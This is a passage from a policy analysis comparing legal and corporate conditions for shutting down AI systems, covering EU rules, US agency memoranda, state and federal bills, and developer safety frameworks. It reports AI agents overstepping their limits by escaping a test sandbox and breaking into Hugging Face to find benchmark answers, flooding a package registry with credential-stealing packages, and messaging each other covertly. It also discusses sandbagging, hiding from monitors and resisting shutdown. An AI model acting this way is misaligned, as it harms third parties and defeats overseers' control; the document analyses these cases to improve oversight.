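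A neighbouring paragraph is much easier to apply. It requires some public bodies to check that a high-risk system is in the EU's database before they use it. If the system is not there, they "shall not use that system". Two officials who check the database will reach the same answer, but they will learn little about whether the system is safe.

An organisation that breaches either duty by keeping its system running risks a fine. The maximum under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Authorities must consider whether the company was negligent or acted on purpose, and whether it reported the breach itself. The article sets no fine for stopping a system needlessly, but the company bears the commercial cost.

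Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus delayed both along with other high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* and *Article 26*, the supplier and the agency have until December 2027 to comply. The recitals to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attribute part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. Those standards also matter for shutdown, because a provider has to know what conformity requires before it can recognise a breach.

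### US agencies and missing safeguards

The US federal government's rule for its own AI also applies when a system does not comply with requirements, but it has fewer requirements. The White House budget office, OMB, issued the rule in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. If a high-impact use of AI does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

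The seven minimum practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The duty to stop the system can apply even if nobody has been hurt, and an inspector could check most of the practices from written records.

This condition is weak because a harmful system can have complete documentation. If monitoring reveals a problem, M-25-21 calls for "appropriate mitigations" but does not expressly require the agency to stop using the system. The memorandum it replaced, M-24-10 of March 2024, directed agencies to stop using an AI system as soon as practicable if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough. That condition was vaguer, but it covered harmful systems with complete documentation, which the current one misses. A White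 House list of OMB memoranda through late June 2026 includes no successor to M-25-21.

Agencies also judge their own compliance, and they can avoid the duty in several ways. An official can determine in writing that a use is not high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can certify the use as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which exempts it from the minimum practices. The officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

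The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026, and agencies used most of these options. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Energy Department reclassified two uses at a national laboratory as not high-impact, including Microsoft's office assistant. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

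Some changes at the Department of Homeland Security are harder to assess. The department published its updated inventory in July, after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage, though the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The agency also retired a program that had scored noncitizens since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. A Brookings Institution researcher could only guess that the program had not worked as intended.

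The same rule led some agencies to stop systems and others to relabel them as not high-impact. Relabelling is sometimes right, but the duty to stop is only as strong as the test for leaving the high-impact category. M-25-21 requires agencies to document such a decision in writing and publish a summary. It would help to require them to keep the earlier record too, so that outsiders can compare it with the new one.

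M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that gets the answer wrong. Homeland Security has since let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman objected that the waivers never expire and need no independent review or public notice. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting and annual review should still apply to waivers of the seven practices. They do not cover waivers of the department's other rules.

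### The Rite Aid order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote a more demanding condition for one company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegation, and a federal court approved the settlement in February 2024.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rite Aid may not use face recognition in its shops at all for five years. A separate clause covers any automated biometric system that the company uses for security or surveillance, such as one that recognises voices or the way people walk. It would govern face recognition too, but only after the ban ends. Rite Aid must discontinue such a system if either of these is true:

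- It lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate.
- It has reason to believe that wrong outputs risk causing consumers substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress, and changes to its monitoring programme do not substantially remove the risk in good time.

The accuracy condition is unusual because it requires a system to stop unless the company can show that the system works. Under most triggers, a system must stop only after somebody shows that it is dangerous. The accuracy condition suits a system with a narrow job and outputs that staff can check. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, since no test covers everything that people ask such a model to do.

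Even for face recognition, "likely to be accurate" is unclear without a measure of accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop in a week and ten of them are on its list of known thieves. The system spots all ten but also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 100 innocent people. It classifies 99% of visitors correctly, but about ten in every eleven alerts are wrong. The order defines an output as, among other things, a "match" or "alert", so the share of alerts that are wrong is probably the relevant figure. Setting a maximum for that share would have removed the doubt.

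The rest of the order makes the conditions easier to check. Staff must record whether they judged each output to be inaccurate. The company must test each system before deployment and at least once a year, under conditions close to those in its shops, and investigate every complaint. It must consider all of this when deciding whether it has reason to believe there is a risk, so it cannot rely on good laboratory results and ignore complaints.

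Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Rite Aid first judges whether it must stop its own system, but others can review that judgement. The court kept jurisdiction to enforce the settlement. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the shutdown clause is now mainly useful as a model for other drafters.

### SB 1047's written conditions

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to write their own shutdown conditions. Its final text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or modified version that the developer controls. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of shutdown because it includes models still in training, but narrower because copies that other people control could keep running.

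The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to have a written safety protocol describing "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The bill did not specify those conditions. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

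It makes sense for the developer to write the condition, because it knows more than a legislature about how its models fail and what its staff can measure. The danger is that it writes a condition that will never be met, such as "if the chief executive concludes that catastrophe is certain". The bill gave some protection against this by requiring the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked this every year. Developers also had a general duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, which a plainly useless condition might have breached.

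Misjudging the condition could have led to a large penalty. The state's attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation, if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does not require developers to write stopping conditions, but it binds them to any they do write. A developer that writes a precise condition therefore takes on a legal duty that a rival with a vaguer framework avoids. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required both developers to write one.

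### Developers' own rules

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on its own models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It did so because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks. OpenAI also tightened network access and permissions in its research systems.

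The pause was apparently a response to the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed about four weeks earlier. It gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards but came too late to be an emergency stop.

The next pause was wider and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Both pauses affected research, and neither shut down a product that customers were using.

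It is unclear whether a written condition required either pause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had one that might have applied. If a model reached the "Critical" capability level in an area such as hacking, the company was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. By August, OpenAI was treating its models as having reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused its largest planned run, but "further development" could also cover every smaller run, and even the safety work needed to end the halt. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its rules, and "further development" is a good candidate for revision.

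OpenAI has a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the EU AI Act and uses legal thresholds for computing power. The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. To find out whether a catastrophic risk requires a halt, an employee would first have to determine which document applies.

According to OpenAI's November account, a central system can now stop the model output of a job, meaning a single training or testing task, within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If an agent reaches the internet at midnight and an engineer notices and orders a halt at six, the job will have kept running for six hours after the escape. Stopping the output also does not undo what the model has already done, and a program it started on another company's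 server could keep running. A shutdown condition to match this capability would need to set how soon staff must notice an escape and which of them can order a halt without asking permission.

Anthropic's halting conditions have become less strict. Under version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if the model crossed a capability threshold and Anthropic could not put the required safeguards or adequate interim measures in place. This was a full shutdown trigger, and it included a condition for bringing the model back. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under this version, the company would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

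Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. That concern is serious, but leading the race is a poor trigger for a duty to stop. An engineer can test whether a model passes a threshold, but Anthropic cannot inspect the unreleased rival models that determine whether it leads. The condition is also not met if the company is in second place, however dangerous its model is.

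Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is mainly a set of checks before launch. Under the September 2025 version, the company tests models for "critical capability levels", at which they could cause severe harm without safeguards. If a model reaches one, a governance body must approve a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) before external release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same review also covers large-scale internal use. The first version (2024) was closer to a halting rule. It described putting development or deployment on hold if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, but the company could choose additional protocols instead.

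A launch check works well before a model is released, because the company can delay the release. It is less useful against a danger that appears six months after release, when thousands of businesses depend on the model. Anthropic's version 2 dealt with that case most directly. None of the three companies has to match the others' conditions, though OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

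### Who should judge

All these duties leave the first decision to the organisation that would lose money, time or reputation by stopping. The conflict of interest is strongest at a developer, where a halt can delay a product worth billions and the people who must order the halt may own shares in the company. This can distort the decision even when everyone is honest, because a team that badly wants a system to be "not high-impact" will find arguments for that view more easily than arguments against it.

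The usual reply, which is largely true, is that only the developer sees the evidence in time. When an unreleased model gets onto the internet from inside a company's network, no regulator is watching the logs, and people outside the company may not know the model exists. Outsiders can also be wrong. Anthropic argued that officials were wrong about Fable 5.

The developer must be able to act first, but that does not mean the same people should decide whether they were right to keep going, or when to restart. Existing texts already divide these tasks to some extent. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to inform the authority as well as the supplier, so the supplier cannot hide the warning. OMB requires a reviewer who had no part in developing a system to examine its impact assessment, although that reviewer works for the same agency.

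These arrangements are weakest when an organisation reviews a warning and decides not to stop its system. That decision may leave no trace, unlike a shutdown, which leaves computers idle and customers annoyed. A rule could require the organisation to record each such decision, with the evidence and the name of the person who made it, and to send serious cases to an outside reviewer within a day. The organisation would still act first, but someone outside it would know about the serious cases.

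## Triggers based on harm

A clause that says "halt if harm is documented" is too broad to be a good trigger. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users harms somebody every day, even if only in minor ways such as giving a shopkeeper the wrong tax deadline. The clause would cover the shopkeeper's late-filing fine as well as a poisoned water supply. Legislators have therefore added numerical thresholds, lists of particular harms, or both.

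The table compares four texts. Two are federal bills from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The others are California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", as quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Only the two bills would let an official halt a model on these grounds. The California and EU definitions trigger a report, but anyone who writes a shutdown clause may well borrow from them.

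| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "the death of not fewer than 10 individuals" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | Same as the FRONTIER Act | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" |
| Money or property | "economic damages of not less than $100,000,000" | "more than $1,000,000,000 in damage to, or loss of, property" | Same amount, also for property | "serious harm to property or the environment" |
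| Other harm | None | None | None | "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| Past or future | Past | "a foreseeable and material risk" | Same definition, but a report under it requires past harm | Past |
| Causal link | "causes" | "materially contribute" | "materially contribute" | "directly or indirectly leads to" |
| Number of incidents | Not stated | "a single incident" | "a single incident" | Not stated |
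| Type of conduct | "unintended by a developer or operator" | Help with certain weapons; a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Nearly the same list | Any |
| Consequence | Homeland Security may order a halt | Commerce may order a halt if the risk is also imminent | Report to the state | Report to the regulator |

The FRONTIER Act requires more than 50 casualties, so an accident with exactly 50 would not meet the threshold, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figure as "50+". The bill counts deaths and serious injuries together, while the AI Kill Switch Act counts only deaths. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 defines a serious injury.

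### Past harm and likely harm

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that an incident "has occurred" before ordering a shutdown. If an AI system has killed nine hospital patients and a tenth is on a ventilator, those deaths are not yet grounds for a shutdown order, though one of the bill's other categories, such as loss of control, might apply.

The FRONTIER Act has the large advantage of requiring only a risk of harm, so the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model before anyone had died. But the bill does not specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose testers estimate a one in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen within a year, and that the release would kill 10,000 people. One official might find the 99.9% chance of no release reassuring, while another might multiply the two figures, get ten expected deaths, and call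 the risk material. Under US securities law, whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude, and a court might borrow that approach. The bill also does not specify who must be able to foresee the harm, and a developer's engineers may know of a weakness that nobody in government could have guessed.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words, but the definition has less effect there. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the statute's four kinds of reportable incident apply only after harm has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the institute thinks no developer can judge that with confidence. A California executive order has since called for an updated definition.

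The FRONTIER Act drops the harm requirement from most of its reporting duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government could then see a great deal but "still only act on large events". This is half right, because the Secretary could act before a large event happened but would have to foresee one. Even a model that seemed certain to kill 20 people at a time would never meet that condition.

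### Lost money and damaged property

In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update destroyed very little, but Delta Air Lines alone estimated its losses at $500 million. If an AI system had caused the same outage by mistake, Delta's losses would have been five times the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold.

The answer would be less certain under the FRONTIER Act, even if the total ran to several billion dollars, because the Act counts only damage to property or loss of it. A cancelled flight costs an airline money without damaging anything it owns. A lawyer could reply that a computer that will not start is damaged property, and then argue about whether to measure the damage by the cost of the repair or by the value of the work the computer would have done that week.

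The bill's definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency or wiped data would probably count. It excludes "the loss of value of equity", so a fall in a company's share price can't meet the threshold by itself. SB 53 also covers intangible property but has no such exclusion. A shareholder could argue that a $2 billion fall in the value of shares is damage to property, though it would be strange to treat an ordinary market decline as a catastrophe.

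The U.S. House of Representatives print of the AI Kill Switch Act does not define "economic damages", so it is unclear whose losses count. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. If a trading firm lost that much through an AI system today, the loss could be a covered incident even though the firm had hurt mainly itself. A drafter could avoid this by counting only losses to people other than the developer and operator. The drafter should also decide whether to subtract gains from losses, since other airlines often fill more seats when one airline cancels flights.

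### Digital damage under the EU definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act defines such incidents only for AI systems, and legislators did not adapt the definition when they added rules for models. The Institute for Law & AI tests the definition on a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers.

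Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The institute found no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is "serious harm to property", but property in rules about AI systems appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

The word "physical" does not appear in that part of the definition, so a court could disagree. The European Commission's guidelines also extend the term, for models, to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Hugging Face's servers were not part of the model's infrastructure, but the breach was arguably "related to the model", since the model carried it out. One of the Commission's examples supports this reading because it mentions "(self-)exfiltration", in which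 a model itself causes the breach by copying its own weights out of a secure environment.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. It calls for a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason OpenAI didn't report the May incident.

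The institute wants courts to read the definition in light of its purpose, which is to keep the regulator informed. That argument is persuasive for a reporting duty, because a report is little burden and is not treated as an admission of wrongdoing under the code. It would be less persuasive if the same definition could be used to order a product offline, since the developer could fairly complain that it had no warning. A shutdown clause can remove the doubt about what counts as property by defining it to include "data, software and computer services, with or without physical damage".

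### Counting incidents

Whether harms are added together can matter more than the size of the threshold. Suppose a faulty update reaches an AI system in 60 hospitals overnight, and the system then kills one patient in each. If incidents are counted by cause, there is one incident with 60 deaths, which exceeds the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If each accident counts separately, there are 60 incidents with one death each, all far below the threshold.

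The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both require the harm to arise from "a single incident", but neither defines "incident". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June discussion draft for the FRONTIER Act did not contain the phrase, unlike the state laws. The sponsors added it to the July bill, which narrowed the definition of harm.

The same question arose in insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two plane strikes were separate "occurrences", each worth up to about $3.5 billion. Insurers whose policy form defined "occurrence" had to pay for only one, but a jury found nine others, whose forms did not define it, liable for two.

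Deciding what counts as one incident is harder for AI because copies of one model run in thousands of places at once and share its faults. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to "conduct" that causes ten deaths rather than to a single incident, and conduct can mean one act or a long series of them. The bill also sets no period within which the deaths must occur, so ten deaths spread over six years might qualify. A clearer clause would count together "all harm within any 12 months that results from the same defect, update or instruction". Somebody would still have to identify the shared cause, but that is usually easier than deciding what "incident" means.

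### Cause and intention

Suppose an AI triage tool ranks a man with chest pain as low priority, a nurse accepts the ranking, the only cardiologist is stuck in traffic, and the man dies. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the question is whether the tool's conduct "causes" the death. US courts usually take this to mean that the death would not have happened without that conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court applied that test to a drug law that used the words "results from", and observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser link. Under this test, the tool did not cause the death if the cardiologist would have arrived too late even if the tool had ranked the man as high priority.

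The FRONTIER Act requires a looser causal link. The tool "materially contributes" to the death if its ranking played a real part, even if the traffic did too. The EU's wording, "directly or indirectly leads to", is broader still and would almost certainly cover this death. That wording also matters for unreleased models, which may fall outside the EU Act. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's indirect role was enough to bring the incident within the Act.

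"Materially contribute" is probably the best of the three wordings for a shutdown trigger. A strict causal test is hard to meet quickly when several things have gone wrong, and a test that counts indirect contributions would be too broad, because almost any widely used software contributes indirectly to some deaths.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only conduct that is "unintended by a developer or operator", so it excludes intended conduct even when the resulting harm is unintended. If an insurer's AI system refuses expensive treatments as the insurer designed it to, and 12 patients die, the bill does not apply because the insurer intended the refusals.

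The word "or" is also ambiguous. Suppose a company that operates a model deliberately uses it to cripple a rival, causing $400 million in damage. The developer did not intend this. The Secretary can act if the clause requires only that one of the two did not intend the conduct, but not if it requires that neither did. Under the second reading, the clause would cover an accident but not a deliberate attack by the operator. Replacing the phrase with "that the developer did not intend, whatever the operator intended" would cover the attack.

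The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 apply regardless of what the developer or operator intended, but they cover only certain conduct, including cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Those crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an official would have to decide what counts as the equivalent of intent in an AI system. Neither text lists negligent killing, the crime that most resembles a fatal software mistake. Both exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

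### Who documents the harm

"Harm is documented" might mean that a customer has sent an angry email or that a coroner has reached a verdict. The two could be a year apart. Real texts do better on deadlines than on evidence:

| Text | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company "becomes aware" of a covered incident | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
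| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not stated | "without undue delay" |

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent risks of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for ordinary reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

"Becomes aware" is weak wording for a clause with a money threshold, because the losses appear in customers' accounts. A company that knows of $60 million in losses can avoid learning of another $50 million by not asking. "Reasonable belief" is better because the company cannot wait for a final total. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they gain nothing by choosing not to look.

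None of the four definitions specifies what proves a death or a loss. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require a company's report to contain any particular evidence. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of the incident. A shutdown clause could specify the evidence it requires, such as a hospital's written finding that the system contributed to a death, or losses that customers have certified in writing. Customers who hope to sue may exaggerate their losses, so the clause should also let someone independent check their figures within a few days.

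### An example with 40 errors

A logistics company uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries. Over four months the agent makes 40 separate errors, each sending goods to the wrong place. Three errors leave hospitals without a drug, and in each case a patient dies. The other 37 halt production at factories, which lose $300 million in sales. The largest single loss is $25 million. The goods all turn up undamaged, and nobody intended the errors. In this example, the company, the developer and the underlying model are large enough for every text to apply.

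| Text | Threshold met? | Deciding words | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, if one fault lies behind the errors | "conduct" | Adding "in a single incident" |
| FRONTIER Act | No | "doing any of the following" | Adding serious accidents to the list of conduct, and lowering the numbers |
| SB 53 | No | The same words | The same changes |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes, at the first death | "death of a person" | Removing the three deaths |

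Three deaths are too few to trigger the AI Kill Switch Act, but lost sales are a natural example of economic damages, and $300 million is three times the threshold. The outcome then depends on whether the Secretary may add the losses together. If the agent kept misreading one type of address, it is natural to treat the errors as one course of conduct. If the errors are unrelated, the company can argue that there were 40 separate pieces of conduct and that the worst caused $25 million in losses. The Secretary could answer that Congress knew how to write "a single incident" and did not do so here.

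The FRONTIER Act does not cover the case because the casualties and losses are too low, there were 40 events rather than one, and lost sales may not be property. Even if one wrong delivery had killed 500 people, the bill's definition would not cover it, because a wrong delivery is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a listed crime, and the agent did not evade anyone's control. The bill's coverage depends mainly on its list of conduct, although people describe the bill by its numbers. SB 53 has the same limit. The three deaths might still be reportable under SB 53 as a "loss of control" that caused death, but the statute does not define that term.

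The EU definition applies once one patient dies, if the missing drug led at least indirectly to the death. If no one died, it would apply only if the $300 million counted as serious harm to property, which is doubtful if property means physical objects. The EU text has the lowest threshold, but it requires only a report, so the agent keeps scheduling deliveries.

### Whether to use a number

A numerical threshold gives companies and officials a shared reference point before anything goes wrong. An operator can set an alarm at five deaths or $50 million in damage, and an insurer can price the risk of reaching ten deaths. Without a number, disputes can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of the incidents that companies must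 report was still not settled.

Numerical thresholds are also hard to abuse. An official who dislikes a company can call its model an unacceptable risk more easily than they can invent ten deaths. The US government published no evidence that Fable 5 had killed anyone or caused a large loss, so Lutnick could not have justified restricting it under a threshold of past harm. Whether that is an advantage depends on who was right about the jailbreak, because if the government was right, it would have had to wait for an attack before restricting the model.

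The main objection to counting past harm is that it delays the shutdown. An AI agent can do a lot of damage between the first death and the tenth, and an official needs time to confirm each death. The threshold also ignores how widely people use a system. Ten deaths caused by a tool in one hospital would be terrible, but a fleet of driverless cars might cause ten deaths in a year while preventing hundreds.

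Harm spread thinly across many people is even harder to deal with. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot for medical advice, and its mistakes raise each user's risk of dying that year by one in five million. That makes 20 extra deaths, twice the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. But if about 1% of the users die in an ordinary year, that is already a million deaths, and chance alone can easily shift the total by a thousand. Nobody could detect the extra 20 deaths or say which patients they were. Lowering the threshold to five deaths would not help. It might help to test the chatbot's advice regularly and require a halt if the share of dangerous answers passed a stated limit.

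Similarly, the Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require developers to report events they can observe, such as the theft of unreleased model weights or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm followed, as well as near misses. That list would be too broad for automatic shutdown, since stolen weights may be a reason to improve security rather than to shut down the original model. But an operator could use some of those events as early triggers and keep a harm threshold as a backstop. If the threshold were ten deaths, an official could act once it was reached, even if experts still disagreed about what had gone wrong inside the model.

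## Triggers based on unauthorised action and loss of control

A clause can also require a halt because a system did something nobody permitted, even if it hurt no one. Similarly, if a set of railway points moves without a command, staff take it out of use rather than waiting for a derailment. These triggers can apply much earlier than harm thresholds, but someone has to establish what the system was permitted to do and, under some texts, what it was trying to do.

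The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act contains three triggers of this kind: interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario". Any one of them lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, even if nobody has died and no money has been lost. The sponsors' own example, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, is a good test case for all three.

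### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. The models ran under reduced safeguards in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on hard tasks got onto the internet, passed messages to one another although they were supposed to work alone, and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers.

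*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. The agents responsible ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. It then deactivated the research model, according to an update to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026).

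Similar behaviour had appeared weeks earlier, during training. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using internet access it was not supposed to have, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the wider pattern. Unlike any harm threshold, a rule requiring staff to halt any job that reached the internet without permission would have given them grounds to act about six weeks before the break-in.

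### Interference with a shutdown

The first clause covers "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the technology. It is the easiest of the three to apply, because the basic evidence is that someone ordered a shutdown and the system kept running.

The interference clause does not specify who must interfere. The concealment clause covers only concealment "by such technology", and the absence of those words here suggests that interference by a person also counts. An engineer who disables the stop command to save a favourite project would then cause a covered incident, even if the model did nothing unusual. The drafters may have intended this, since the stop command would not work regardless of who disabled it.

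"Interference" is also broader than "sabotage". A network fault that delays the command by 20 minutes interferes with it in the everyday sense, but a court might decide that "interference" implies some purpose because it appears beside "sabotage". The clause also does not specify whose instruction counts. A customer who clicks "stop" on a coding agent has told one copy to abandon one task. This is very different from shutting down a model that serves millions of people, and the Secretary should not be involved if the agent spends another ten seconds saving a file.

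A more exact version might read: "The system is still producing output 60 seconds after an authorised person sent the stop command through the designated channel." An operator could check this from two timestamps without knowing why the system kept going. A network fault would also meet the condition, but it is useful to know that a stop command failed even when the cause is ordinary.

### Concealment from monitoring

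The next clause covers concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Of the three, a concealed action is the easiest to prove, because an investigator can compare the monitor's records with an independent source, such as a bank's ledger, and look for what is missing.

An agent can keep information from a monitor without trying to hide it. If an agent sends a customer's tax return over an ordinary encrypted connection, the company's network monitor cannot read the contents, but the customer would be right to complain if the return were sent unencrypted. The Hugging Face agents left messages for one another in places where OpenAI had not expected to find any. OpenAI calls these channels unauthorised, but most of what it describes looks like an effort to share information, and concealment may have been only a side effect.

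Concealed capability is harder to establish. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A low score might also come from a badly worded question, so testers have to obtain the better performance some other way and then rule out ordinary explanations for the low score. The bill also excludes whatever happens during structured testing, so the clause would not cover a model that hid its hacking skills from a safety test.

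A shutdown clause would be better if it referred to records: "The system deletes or alters a record that its operator requires, or reports an action in a way that an independent log contradicts." This wording covers less than the bill does because it leaves out hidden capabilities and intentions. Those could justify further testing, but an official would struggle to prove either during an emergency.

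### Goals that nobody intended

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the technology pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", but does not define "goal" or "intended". Nobody can observe a model's goal directly, so an official would have to infer it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which is one source of evidence. During the intrusion, an agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Such direct evidence is rare, and written reasoning does not always match what drives a model's behaviour. The developer also usually holds the only copy of it.

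Behaviour is the other source of evidence about a system's goal. If someone blocks a system's route to a result and it finds another, it is reasonable to call that result its goal. By this standard, the agents' goal was to find answers to the benchmark, which is what OpenAI had asked them to do. The evidence is that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198 that OpenAI found its models had never solved.

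The incident may therefore not meet the bill's definition. Rep. Ted Lieu wrote in an article on his office's website that the model was not malicious and was "just trying to finish its homework". If so, it pursued the assigned goal by forbidden means. OpenAI's first statement similarly described models going to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". A month later, however, OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

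A government lawyer could answer that breaking into Hugging Face was a goal, and one that nobody at OpenAI intended. Some agents also drifted from their tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. Many already had a correct answer but carried on for days because they believed the grader would check how they had found it. These agents were arguably trying to satisfy the grader, while OpenAI wanted to measure their skill. Both lawyers would be describing the same events, so the result depends on how broadly each describes the goal, and the bill gives no guidance on that.

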